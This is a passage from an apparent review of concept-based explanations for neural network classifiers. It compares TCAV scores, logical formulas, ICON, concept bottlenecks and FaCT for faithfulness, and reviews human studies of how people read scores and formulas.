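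Contrastive explanations depend less on monotonicity. If erasing only part of a set changes the prediction, that part is a smaller contrastive set, so the original was not minimal. Canizales and colleagues use this to prove that the quick check gives the right definition even without monotonicity, and they conclude that violations do not affect these results. But the proof requires checking every smaller set, and XpEnum tries restoring only one concept at a time. In the odd-number example, it starts by erasing all three concepts, which changes the prediction. Restoring any one changes the prediction back to "truck", so XpEnum stops and reports all three as minimal, although erasing wheels alone would have been enough. The search that tries small sets first avoids this error.

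For a linear head, an exact check is possible. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) fixes some activations and lets all the others take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose the score of "cat" minus the score of "dog" is

3a + 2b − c − 1

and the picture has a = 0.9. If only a is fixed, the worst values for "cat" are b = 0 and c = 1, which leave a difference of 0.7. The activation a is therefore sufficient against "dog", whatever b and c are. The method repeats this check for every rival class and removes activations until none can go. It needs no assumption about monotonicity, but the activations must have known limits.

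In a network that distinguished cats, dogs and birds, the resulting sets contained on average 354 to 434 of the 512 activations, depending on the order of removal. Hoarau and colleagues call each neuron a concept, but the neurons have no names, and a list of 354 would be too long to help a reader much even if they did. The sets are this large partly because single neurons carry less information than concept directions, and partly because the guarantee is much stronger. It covers every value of the free activations, while the quick check behind an explanation like {taxi} covers only one setting of the other concepts.

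## Faithfulness: what the network uses and what the explanation reports

Because formulas can express combinations that a list of scores cannot, it is tempting to conclude that they are also more faithful. Barbiero and colleagues' objection to importance scores points in this direction, and Canizales and colleagues criticise earlier methods for judging only one concept at a time. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

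1. The network combines concepts in ways that a list of scores cannot express.
2. A form of explanation that cannot express the combination misreports it.
3. The search for a formula finds the combination that the network uses.

If all three were true, a formula would be the more faithful explanation. Each of them holds only in some cases.

### Whether the network needs a formula

A whole network certainly computes more than a weighted sum of concepts. But researchers usually explain a decision from the activations of a late layer, and the part of the network after that layer is often linear. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, describe the head as typically a single linear layer. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write out what such a head computes. If w holds the weights of a class, then, apart from a constant,

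class output = w · a = |w| (v · a)

where v is w scaled to length 1. The output is the position of the activations along one direction, multiplied by an importance. If the class depends on striped AND triangle, the encoder has already combined the two, and the head only reads off the result.

A perfectly faithful explanation of a linear head is easy to find but useless: the network predicts "truck" because the activations lie far along the "truck" direction. The explanation becomes informative only when someone replaces that direction with a sum of directions for concepts such as wheels and metal, and this replacement can be inaccurate. At a linear head, a formula can express more than TCAV scores, which keep only the signs of slopes, but no more than a full weighted sum.

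### Whether an incomplete explanation is wrong

The classes "striped AND triangle" and "striped OR triangle" can have identical TCAV scores. These scores correctly describe slopes, so they don't mislead a reader who knows what they measure, but they give less information than a formula would. With exclusive-or, however, both concepts can score 0.5, and the significance test then leads the analyst to conclude wrongly that neither matters.

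The premise also counts against formulas. When a network adds up two signs of arthritis, a formula over the rounded signs treats totals of 1.35 and 1.15 alike, although the network distinguishes between them. Under this premise, the better form of explanation is the one that fits the computation, and an analyst often doesn't know beforehand which one does.

### Whether the search finds the right combination

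The weakest premise is that the explanation reports what the network uses. Mu and Andreas choose formulas by how much they overlap with a neuron's firing, and Barbiero and colleagues choose them largely by how well they predict examples. Neither criterion measures how the network arrives at its output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is A OR B. The table compares this network with three candidate explanations. (The last column is an addition to the original example.)

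| Situation | A | B | Network | "A" | "B" | "A AND B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A changed to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, B changed to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, every candidate explanation matches the network. Choosing the shortest one gives either "A" or "B", which are equally short and both incomplete. The only way to distinguish them from "A OR B" is to change one node at a time.

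Correlated concepts behave much like A and B. A better search does not solve the problem either, since La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal algorithm guarantees only the highest overlap. Canizales and colleagues handle this better by choosing sets of concepts based on how the prediction changes when they are erased. How much this proves depends on how cleanly the erasure works.

### Entangled directions

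None of this makes directions trustworthy. Nicolson and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against them. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset: one where every combination of properties was equally likely, one where only triangles could be red, and one where red and triangle always occurred together.

Several directions were fitted for each concept and compared by cosine similarity. Red and triangle had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, their directions were almost as similar to each other as repeated fits of the same concept. The two concepts are therefore entangled, meaning that pictures with triangles lie further along the direction labelled "red" than pictures without them.

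A small overlap between concept directions is enough to make TCAV scores misleading. Suppose the triangle direction is (1, 0), the red direction is (0.2, 0.98), and the class output has the gradient (5, 0) at every picture, so the output rises only with triangle. The output's slope is 5 along the triangle direction and 1 along the red direction. Both slopes are positive at every picture, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.

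This may be why red scored high for "striped triangle" in the second version, even though the network recognised every striped triangle in the test pictures. Its perfect record shows that it did not require red, but it could still have used red as extra evidence for a triangle. The rule

striped AND (triangle OR red)

makes no mistakes either when every red object is a triangle. A picture of a red striped square would have tested this directly. The experiment still demonstrates that the score can't answer the question, since entanglement alone would be enough to produce it.

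### Layers that disagree

Nicolson and colleagues got opposite results from two layers of one network when they tested how the concept "cross" affected the class "solid red square". The concept appeared to raise the class's output at one layer and lower it at the next. Shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so the conflict can't be due to a missing concept. In a network trained on ImageNet photographs, stripes appeared to favour "tiger" and "leopard" at the second-to-last layer tested but to make no difference at earlier layers.

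To measure how common this is, they took the share p of layers at which a concept scored above the level of random directions, and computed

consistency = |2p − 1|

Consistency is 1 when the effect has the same sign in every layer and 0 when the signs split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet, but consistency was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively.

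The two scores conflict because they measure the effects of different changes. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers. For a step v₁ at the earlier layer to have the same effect as a step v₂ at the later one, f(a + v₁) must equal f(a) + v₂ for every activation vector a. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be a linear function plus one that repeats whenever its input shifts by v₁, which is very unlikely in a trained network. Both scores can therefore be correct, but neither measures the concept's effect on the whole network, so the paper recommends testing several layers.

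They also tried to apply TCAV to a melanoma classifier. The concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate at distinguishing pictures showing a clinical sign from random pictures, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the random pictures were replaced with pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign. The classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80–90%. A hospital that wanted to know whether its network relies on the ruler or the lesion would have a fairly good direction for the ruler but poor ones for most of the medical signs.

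### Credit for something the network never saw

In *ICON decomposition* (August 2026), Rane, Simnacher and colleagues tested concept scores on an artifact that could not have influenced training. They trained a VGG16 on skin lesion photographs that contained no microscope lens, then added an artificial lens to a growing share of the melanoma test pictures and to no others. This raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network had never learned to associate the two, so the lens should have had no importance near the output.

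A probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to the activations, assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance, and this share rose with the correlation. CAV scores were high throughout. This is probably because late activations contain a strong signal for melanoma. When only melanoma pictures contain a lens and many of them do, a classifier can predict the lens fairly well by detecting the melanoma. The lens is then predictable from the activations because it appears with melanoma in the test pictures.

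Another test used a network that had learned to rely on the lens. The researchers added a timestamp, which appeared in no training picture, to pictures that contained the lens. With CAVs from an ordinary linear classifier, the timestamp's share of the importance ranged from 0.5% to 11% and varied widely between similar test sets. With CAVs based on covariance, which point along the difference of means, its share was consistently 9%, which was wrong because the network had never seen the timestamp in training.

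The researchers' method, ICON, kept both artifacts below 1% at the last two layers. It also detected the lens when it should have. Across ten networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma pictures, the lens's share of the output's variation among the tested concepts and classes rose from about 0% to 43%.

### How ICON divides the credit

ICON analyzes all the concepts together, along with the class labels. Its first step, partial least squares, finds a weighted sum of concepts and a weighted sum of activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts what this pair accounts for and finds the next pair.

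The second step divides the credit within each pair, starting with the concept that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variation it explains beyond the concepts before it. Since melanoma itself is on the list, the lens gets credit only for variation that melanoma leaves unexplained.

Suppose a sum of activations tracks stripes exactly, and red has a correlation of 0.6 with stripes. Tested alone, red explains 0.6² = 36% of the variation in the sum. ICON puts stripes first and attributes 100% of the variation to it, leaving none for red.

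This is a convention, because no calculation can determine who owns shared variation. Suppose the activations instead follow

0.6 × stripes + 0.5 × red

with both concepts on the same scale and the same correlation. ICON would credit stripes with 84% and red with 16%, even though their weights are nearly equal. The convention suits an analyst who wants few false alarms, but it can understate a shortcut that the network really uses.

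To compare methods against a known answer, the researchers generated small pictures of shapes from a simulator with 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the networks' activations. They changed each concept in the simulator and measured how much of the variation in a layer's activations resulted. The error in the table is the share of importance that a method assigns to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
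|---|---|---|
| two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| one before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best alternatives were standard statistical measures of variance, which also beat probes and CAVs at the two inner layers. ICON is clearly more accurate there, though it still misplaces between a fifth and a third of the importance. As the correlation of irrelevant concepts with relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance the probe gave them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON.

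ICON measures how much of a layer's variation is associated with a concept, which does not establish that the head uses the concept. Even the clean network encoded the lens in its early layers and filtered it out later. The researchers therefore advise following a concept through the layers and confirming the result with another test. For a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy, ICON attributed the output mainly to the person's sex. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated reduced the accuracy to 53%, close to chance. This drop is good evidence that sex was the shortcut, although the probe had also ranked sex highly, along with several other concepts.

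ICON also reports how much of the output's variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. This was about 22% for a network that estimates age from brain scans. A list of TCAV scores includes no comparable figure to show that a concept may be missing or that the network may encode one in a non-linear way.

### Which faults formulas inherit

A formula joins predicates with connectives. The connectives make it more expressive, while the faults above concern the predicates and the data.

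Correlated data can also make a formula misreport what the network uses. Suppose an analyst searched for a formula for the clean network's output "melanoma" in the pictures where the lens and melanoma had a correlation of 0.94. If the network were accurate, the one-literal formula lens(x) would agree with it on most pictures, even though the network never learned to use the lens. If people supply the labels, a few melanomas without a lens are enough to expose the error.

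Predicates computed from entangled directions can hide such an error. In the third version of Elements, the direction for red was almost the same as the one for triangle. Suppose an analyst tests the formula striped AND red on a blue striped triangle:

| Source of the predicate | red(x) | striped AND red | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person's label | false | no | yes |
| an entangled direction | true | yes | yes |

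If we evaluate red(x) with the person's label, the blue triangle shows that the formula is wrong, as it did earlier. But if we evaluate it with the direction, red(x) is true because the object is a triangle, so the formula passes. The formula's structure is correct, since the network does require two properties, but the word "red" is wrong, and adding more connectives can't correct it.

*J-Miner* (2026) gives a real example of predicate errors that improve agreement. It recovers rules from language models that classify text, then runs the rules on concept values that a separate model predicts from the text. The rules agreed with the original classifier more often on these predicted values than on values taken from the classifier itself. *J-Miner* explains that an error which pushes the values towards the classifier's decision can make a rule agree with the classifier where it otherwise would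 not, but cannot make it disagree where it already agreed.

Conflict between layers affects only formulas that depend on a layer, such as a formula for a neuron or one in Con_spec, whose comparisons use directions at a chosen layer. It doesn't affect a formula that connects people's labels to the network's output. Formal guarantees have a similar limit. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) gives conditions under which a small set of concepts is informative about the class, but only relative to the concept values it receives.

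### Bottlenecks added to a finished network

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model turns an existing network into a bottleneck without retraining the encoder. A fitted map converts the activations into concept values, and a new head predicts the class from them. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (June 2026), Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues ask whether those values represent the concepts they are labeled with. They call a map faithful if it recovers the true concepts on the pictures the model will classify.

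Accuracy turns out to be almost no evidence of this. On CIFAR-100, they replaced the concepts with random weighted sums of activations. Accuracy rose with the number of sums, and bottlenecks of the same size with real concepts did only slightly better. A small example shows why. Suppose there are two activations and two meaningless sums, labelled "striped" and "wheels":

"striped" = a₁ + 2a₂
"wheels" = 3a₁ − a₂

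If the original class output was a₁ − a₂, the new head can reproduce it exactly as

(3 × "wheels" − 2 × "striped") / 7

The explanation matches the network on every picture, even though neither word in it means anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear heads. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, where m may be much smaller than the number of activations, then m or more random sums are enough to recover them.

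To detect the problem, they used single-object Elements pictures with 36 classes and gave each bottleneck two heads. One head learned from the bottleneck's concept values, and the other applied the correct rule, which assigns an object to a class by its true colour, shape and texture. The figures are percentages.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned head | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
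| true labels, same kind of picture | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| true labels, very different pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| true labels with 25% random noise | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned head's accuracy does not reveal any of the failures in the concept directions. With directions taken from very different pictures, such as abstract striped patterns, the head still classifies every object correctly, while the correct rule works for only 21% of objects. A search for formulas that agree with the learned head would also miss these failures, rejecting the sensible formula, red AND striped AND square, in favour of whatever odd combination fits the faulty values.

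Random label errors did little harm because they cancel out during fitting. But vision-language models make systematic errors, such as labeling every stretch of water as containing a boat, and the map learns these errors. Grounding DINO, an object detector, often failed to find the concepts in these artificial pictures. Its concept accuracy could still be 85% because most concepts are absent from any one object, so a detector that usually outputs "absent" is usually right.

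Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two warning signs. The first is how easily a simple classifier can tell the concept pictures from the task pictures. Its correlation with the actual errors on Elements was above 0.9, and it needs no concept labels for the task. The second is the correlation between label errors and activations, which seems less reliable. By that measure alone, Grounding DINO was the best of the three labelling models, but the bottleneck built with it did worst under the correct rule. The size of the label errors and the way each bottleneck uses the labels also matter.

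### Concepts that leak other information

Concept values can also contain information that the concepts themselves do not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the class. Suppose "striped" is the only concept, and the head has to distinguish striped triangles from equally common striped squares:

| Picture | True label for striped | Network's value | Head's rule |
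|---|---|---|---|
| striped triangle | 1 | 0.95 | above 0.9: triangle |
| striped square | 1 | 0.85 | below 0.9: square |

The true concept label is the same for the square and the triangle, so no head could exceed 50% accuracy using that label alone. This head reaches 100% because the concept value also encodes shape. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow, which here is 50 percentage points. If a user corrects the square's value by raising it to the true 1, the correction makes the head misclassify the square as a triangle.

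The concept predictions in this example are perfect once rounded. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak information, and that this is hard to notice because it does not hurt performance. It proposes fitting two simple classifiers to predict the class, one from the true concept labels and the other from the predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values contain information about the class that the true labels lack.

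*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses two further tests for leakage. Shuffling the concepts should reduce accuracy to chance, and replacing predicted concepts with the true ones should not reduce it. The paper's proposed model passed both, but a bottleneck with automatically generated concept labels leaked strongly. Joint training is another known cause of leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites work that found this leakage to be significant even when the concepts were uncorrelated.

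Formulas have an advantage here, because rounding 0.95 and 0.85 to "true" removes the hidden information about shape. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc limit on how much information can pass. Vemuri and colleagues' bottleneck lost 12 points of accuracy on CUB through rounding, and part of that accuracy may therefore have come from leakage. But rounding protects against leakage only if the model itself uses the rounded values, not if an analyst rounds them just to extract a formula. It also doesn't help if a unit labelled "spotted" is true for every triangle.

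Leakage is a separate problem from the failures of post-hoc bottlenecks. For example, a direction fitted to unsuitable pictures can misidentify stripes without containing any extra information about the class.

### What each test of faithfulness can show

The tests in use answer different questions:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| agreement with the output | an explanation that gives wrong predictions | a different way to reach the same predictions |
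| deletion and insertion | whether the highest-ranked components affect the output | damage from unnatural activations |
| erasure of a named concept | whether the output depends on what was erased | whether it was only that concept |
| planted ground truth | whether a method finds a known answer | how it performs on other networks |

Agreement with a network's predictions is more useful for rejecting an explanation than for confirming it. Bhusal and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from the concepts that CRAFT had found, and ran the network's head on the rebuilt activations. For the class "train", the network classified only 40% of the pictures correctly, so the concepts must have left out information that the network uses. High agreement is much weaker evidence, because a match in predictions does not guarantee a match in the decision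 process, as *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) also notes.

Kumar and Ahuja demonstrate this by spoiling a correct explanation. They started with the exact weights of a linear head, then randomised the importances, and finally the directions too. They used each version to predict the outputs directly. The last column gives the average difference in class probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

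| Explanation | Same top class | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| exact weights | 100% | 0.000 |
| random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| everything random | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Random importances barely lower agreement on the top class. Another evaluation method, which uses a small neural network trained to convert the concept values back into activations, did even worse. It scored the completely random explanation at 97.6% and the exact one at 9%. As with random bottlenecks, a flexible enough converter can produce good predictions from meaningless concepts.

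With their stricter measure, Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically, limiting each to five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder, still had a difference in probabilities of 0.195, and they conclude that none of the methods was faithful. Their test computes a weighted sum, so this conclusion applies to explanations that a reader is supposed to add up. The test would not fairly assess a formula, which needs a different calculation.

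In a deletion test, the analyst removes concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly accuracy falls. In an insertion test, the analyst starts with no concepts and adds them back. Deletion tests can reveal differences that other measures miss. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), four methods applied to retinal photographs had accuracies of at least 0.99 and insertion scores of 0.98, but their deletion scores ranged from 0.455 to 0.954. In a separate comparison, removing the language-based part of the new method left accuracy unchanged but lowered the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507.

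Kumar and Ahuja nevertheless refuse to use deletion. Setting a concept's value to zero may not remove the concept, and it may produce activations unlike any the network normally encounters, so accuracy could fall for that reason alone. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) raises the same objection and describes a useful control, deleting an equal number of random items. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), which presents CoReX, similarly compares masking only irrelevant concepts with masking those plus the concepts in its rules. Without such a control, a steep drop in accuracy is hard to interpret.

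Deletion can also miss concepts that substitute for each other. If the network computes A OR B and both are present, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, although the output depends on both.

Erasing a named concept comes closer to answering the reader's question, but it depends on the direction being right. Suppose the direction labelled "red" is really the direction for triangle. Erasing "red" will then change the prediction "striped triangle", which seems to confirm that the network uses colour. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* points out more generally that the explanation and the intervention share parameters, so an error in one recurs in the other. Its method regenerates the input instead. For Elements, this would mean recolouring the triangle and running the network again, which needs no concept direction.

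Researchers can avoid that circularity by planting a ground truth, which can describe either the class or the network. In Elements, they know the rule that defines the class but have to assume that an accurate network follows it, and the rule striped AND (triangle OR red) shows that it may not. In the simulator behind the ICON experiments, they changed the concepts and measured the effect on each trained network, so the known answer is about the network itself. Both use networks and pictures much simpler than those that people most need to explain.

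### Exact contributions in FaCT

Another approach is to design the network so that its output is a sum of concept contributions. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this for image classifiers. An ordinary unit adds a constant to its weighted sum, and no input can claim the credit for that constant. FaCT uses layers called B-cos layers, which have no constants. A unit with a weight vector w of length 1 computes

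(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

The cosine measures how well the input x lines up with w, and B is a fixed number above 1. For any one picture, the cosine factor is a single number, so the unit's output is a sum with one term per input. A stack of such layers also reduces to a single weighted sum for each picture, with weights that depend on the picture.

Between two of these layers, FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder whose encoder has no constants either. It converts the activations at each position in the picture into at most 8, 16 or 32 active concepts, chosen from 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only the activations rebuilt from these concepts, so nothing can bypass them. Each class output is then exactly

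contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

For one picture of a school bus, a concept for yellow accounts for 4.3% of the network's output. Each concept's value is an exact sum of contributions from pixels. When the network mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball, the contributions showed that concepts for balls and jerseys had supported both classes.

Adding the autoencoder to the B-cos networks reduced their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. The explanations faithfully describe the new model, but not an ordinary network that someone already uses.

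Exact contributions also do not predict what would happen if a concept were absent. Suppose B = 2, a unit has the weights (0.6, 0.8), and two concepts have the values 3 and 4. The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Deleting the second concept leaves the input (3, 0), whose cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The second concept contributed 3.2, but removing it lowers the output by 3.92 because the first concept's contribution also falls, from 1.8 to 1.08. A list of contributions, unlike a formula, therefore can't distinguish a necessary concept from a merely helpful one.

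Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT by deleting concepts in order of their contribution. This reduced the outputs and the accuracy faster than following the orders given by older importance measures. At one early layer, deleting just a few concepts caused accuracy to collapse, because a small set of concepts contributes to every decision. Such concepts matter to the network but explain little about why it chose one class over another. When the researchers kept these concepts and deleted only others, FaCT's order was still clearly better.

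The guarantee does not cover the concepts' names. The autoencoder produces unlabelled concepts, and the researchers used a separate method based on CLIP to name some of them. This method gave sensible labels such as "balls" and "jerseys", but it gave the name "flexible" to a concept that seemed to respond to players' limbs.

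## Interpretability: what readers can take from scores and formulas

FaCT's exact contributions help only readers who can tell what each concept is. An explanation is interpretable only if people can understand it, but researchers often don't test whether they can. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, complain that papers commonly just appeal to how sensible a result looks. Experiments instead give people a task, such as naming what is in a picture, checking a formula or predicting what a network will do. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

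### Recognising the concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether people could find a meaning in FaCT's concepts. Volunteers saw the ten pictures that activated a concept most strongly and rated the concept from 1 to 5. The 38 volunteers gave much higher ratings to a random sample of 200 FaCT concepts than to 60 ordinary units from a B-cos network.

Some versions of the pictures included heat maps of the pixels behind the concept, which raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. The rating for upward curves, which are hard to guess from whole photographs, rose by 2.5 points. However, the published comparison covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heat maps. Each average came from a few people, so some of these concepts got low ratings by chance and would have scored higher if rated again, even without heat maps. A high rating also doesn't show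 that people agree on what a concept means, since two volunteers can both give a 5 with different concepts in mind.

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 crowd workers a harder task. Most saw pictures with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could find. The interface then added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four scene classes. A comparison group saw ten example pictures per class instead of concepts.

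| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present concepts that workers ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Network's class correctly predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last row counts a prediction as correct if the worker's ticks gave the network's class the highest total. The researchers used only pictures for which perfect ticks would give this result, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Workers lost about 35 points, all through mistakes about what was in the picture. Workers shown example pictures did nearly as well in less time.

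Readers must also recognize the concepts in a formula, and missing one can matter more than it does in a weighted sum. Suppose a reader notices each concept that is present 72% of the time, independently of the others. If a picture contains a bed, a lamp and a curtain, the formula bed AND lamp AND curtain will seem true to this reader only 37% of the time (0.72³). With OR in place of AND, it would seem true 98% of the time. In a weighted sum, missing one concept lowers the total by that concept's weight, which may or may not change the class.

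Explanations should use concepts that are easier to learn than the class being explained, but they often don't. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to a network's activations, and these detected the median Broden concept much less reliably than the network recognised the median scene class (7.6% against 37.5% on a precision measure). The five most important concepts for "bathroom", including toilet, were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

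### What readers conclude

Readers can easily rank concepts by their scores. A reader who sees 0.98 for striped and 0.51 for red knows which concept to look into, and can compare a concept's scores across classes. A long list remains usable because the reader can stop after the first few entries.

A formula gives an exact condition, so a reader can disprove it with a single picture, which isn't possible with a score such as 0.98. For example, one striped triangle outside the class disproves "striped AND triangle".

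Exact conditions are especially useful to people who want a different decision. Jaakkola and colleagues mention automated insurance decisions, where typically only rejected applicants need an explanation. If the explanation is an AND of two facts that guarantees rejection, the applicant knows that at least one of them has to change, although changing one may not be enough. Jaakkola and colleagues can give this guarantee because their classifier is itself a formula. When a formula is instead fitted to a network's outputs, we know only its measured fidelity to the network.

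Scores are easy to misread because a number between 0 and 1 looks familiar. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) asked readers what a feature's percentage meant in an explanation of cancer risk. The answer options included the share of the risk due to the feature, the change in risk if the feature returned to a baseline value, and the average risk of patients with that value. A TCAV score has none of these meanings, though all are reasonable guesses. Someone who sees "striped 0.98" might mistakenly infer that 98% of the class is striped or that the class requires stripes.

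Readers may also assume that a ranked list is complete. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV shows only whether a concept is related to the output, so the most important concept may be missing from the list. They describe a measure for this:

completeness = (accuracy recovered from the concept values − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Completeness is 0.75 if guessing is 10% accurate, the network is 90% accurate, and a classifier that sees only the concept values is 70% accurate. Leaving out a single concept can lower completeness from 1 to 0. This happens when the output is the exclusive-or of ten independent concepts, each present half the time, because knowing any nine of them still leaves both outputs equally likely.

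Readers who misread a formula typically take it for the network's own reasoning. "NOT liver disease AND NOT stroke AND NOT malignancy" sounds like a doctor's argument that a patient will recover, but Barbiero and colleagues' formulas for that task matched the network only 79% of the time. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations were persuasive and often made people rely more on a prediction, even when it was wrong. That could happen because readers take a rule for the machine's actual reasons, though rules could also persuade people in other ways.

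An explanation that is easy to read can make such mistakes more likely. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports a study in which 200 people saw one or more of four common kinds of explanation, including feature importance. All the explanations were faithful to the model, but people still drew conclusions that the explanations did not support, and were overconfident in them. They were less alert to the limits of explanations that seemed easy to understand. The study did not use concept scores, but feature importance has a similar form.

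The best-known experiment in favour of concept scores, which used captioned pictures, did not test how people read them. The later review by Yeh and colleagues reports that almost everyone succeeded with TCAV scores, but the original paper by Kim and colleagues describes no group that saw the scores. The experiment is evidence against heat maps, because its 50 workers, who saw heat maps, were "very confident" about equally often when they were right and when they were wrong.

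The paper describes one doctor's response to the TCAV scores for the eye-disease network. When she saw the high score for a type of aneurysm in the "mild" grade, she said she would like to tell the network to give it less weight. She had found a plausible fault, but one expert's reaction isn't enough to estimate how often readers would find one.

### How length and form affect readers

Counting literals has some support from psychology. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, taught 215 people to recognise invented species of amoeba that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shape of their nuclei. People saw every member and non-member of a species on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory.

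Feldman used 41 logically distinct kinds of species. People made more mistakes when the shortest formula for the species had more literals, and they did better when the members were the smaller group. Together, the two factors explained about half the variation in performance. The second factor may explain why people learn AND more easily than OR, although both take two literals. With two features, AND accepts one of the four combinations and OR accepts three.

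An older experiment had used the six kinds of species with three features and four members out of eight. Feldman gives their shortest formulas as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals, which matches exactly how hard people had found them. But Feldman used approximate methods to shorten the formulas, and two of these lengths are too high. The third species has the formula

(NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c)

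which has four literals, not six, and the fourth needs only five. The second and third species therefore have the same length, even though people find the third harder. The general trend across 41 kinds is better evidence than this exact match.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, calls the result important but notes that it covers only the restricted domain of Boolean concepts. A bigger limitation for explanations is that people in the experiment had to find the rule from examples and never read a formula. A short rule might help much less when people are told what it is.

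Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, had people read formulas. Each of 25 participants answered 60 questions about a simulated car, emergency triage or a hand game. For each question, they saw a situation and a formula, written in words as an indented list, and decided whether the formula held in that situation. Some formulas described badly designed agents, so participants could not rely on common sense.

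The participants were right 92.6% of the time and took 32.5 seconds on average. Disjunctive normal form (DNF), which many researchers assume is the easiest to read, had no significant advantage in accuracy, speed or confidence. With 25 people, the study could have missed a modest advantage, but its results give no reason to convert a short formula to DNF if that makes it longer. People took more time on larger formulas and were less confident in their answers, but their accuracy did not measurably change.

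Participants made more mistakes with formulas that negated whole groups, such as A AND NOT (B OR C). The statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.046, in a table of 24 tests), but 23 of the 25 participants also said "none of" was hard. In DNF, this formula becomes A AND NOT B AND NOT C, which avoids the problem and has the same number of literals.

The main study left out two forms because pilot participants would not engage with such long formulas. One of them lists every true row of the truth table in full, which is what the mechanical procedure for DNF produces before simplification.

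The subject of the formula affected accuracy, speed and confidence. Many participants found the hand game hardest, and some blamed the arithmetic it required. A literal such as "pulse is not between 40 and 70" takes more work than "striped", but each adds one to a count of literals.

Lage and colleagues measured these effects in more detail. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stall, so this group was better than average at the task. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien, a subject nobody knows anything about beforehand. Each line of a rule set gave a condition in DNF and the recommendation to make if it held.

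| Change to the rules | Typical effect on time per question |
|---|---|
| one more line | about 1 second longer |
| one more term in each recommendation | about 2 seconds longer |
| one more compound condition to work out | about 6 seconds longer |
| compound conditions written out instead of defined by name | about 8 to 13 seconds shorter |

The rule sets in the length experiment had 2, 5 or 10 lines. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, so the results concern how people read rules, not whether the rules describe any network.

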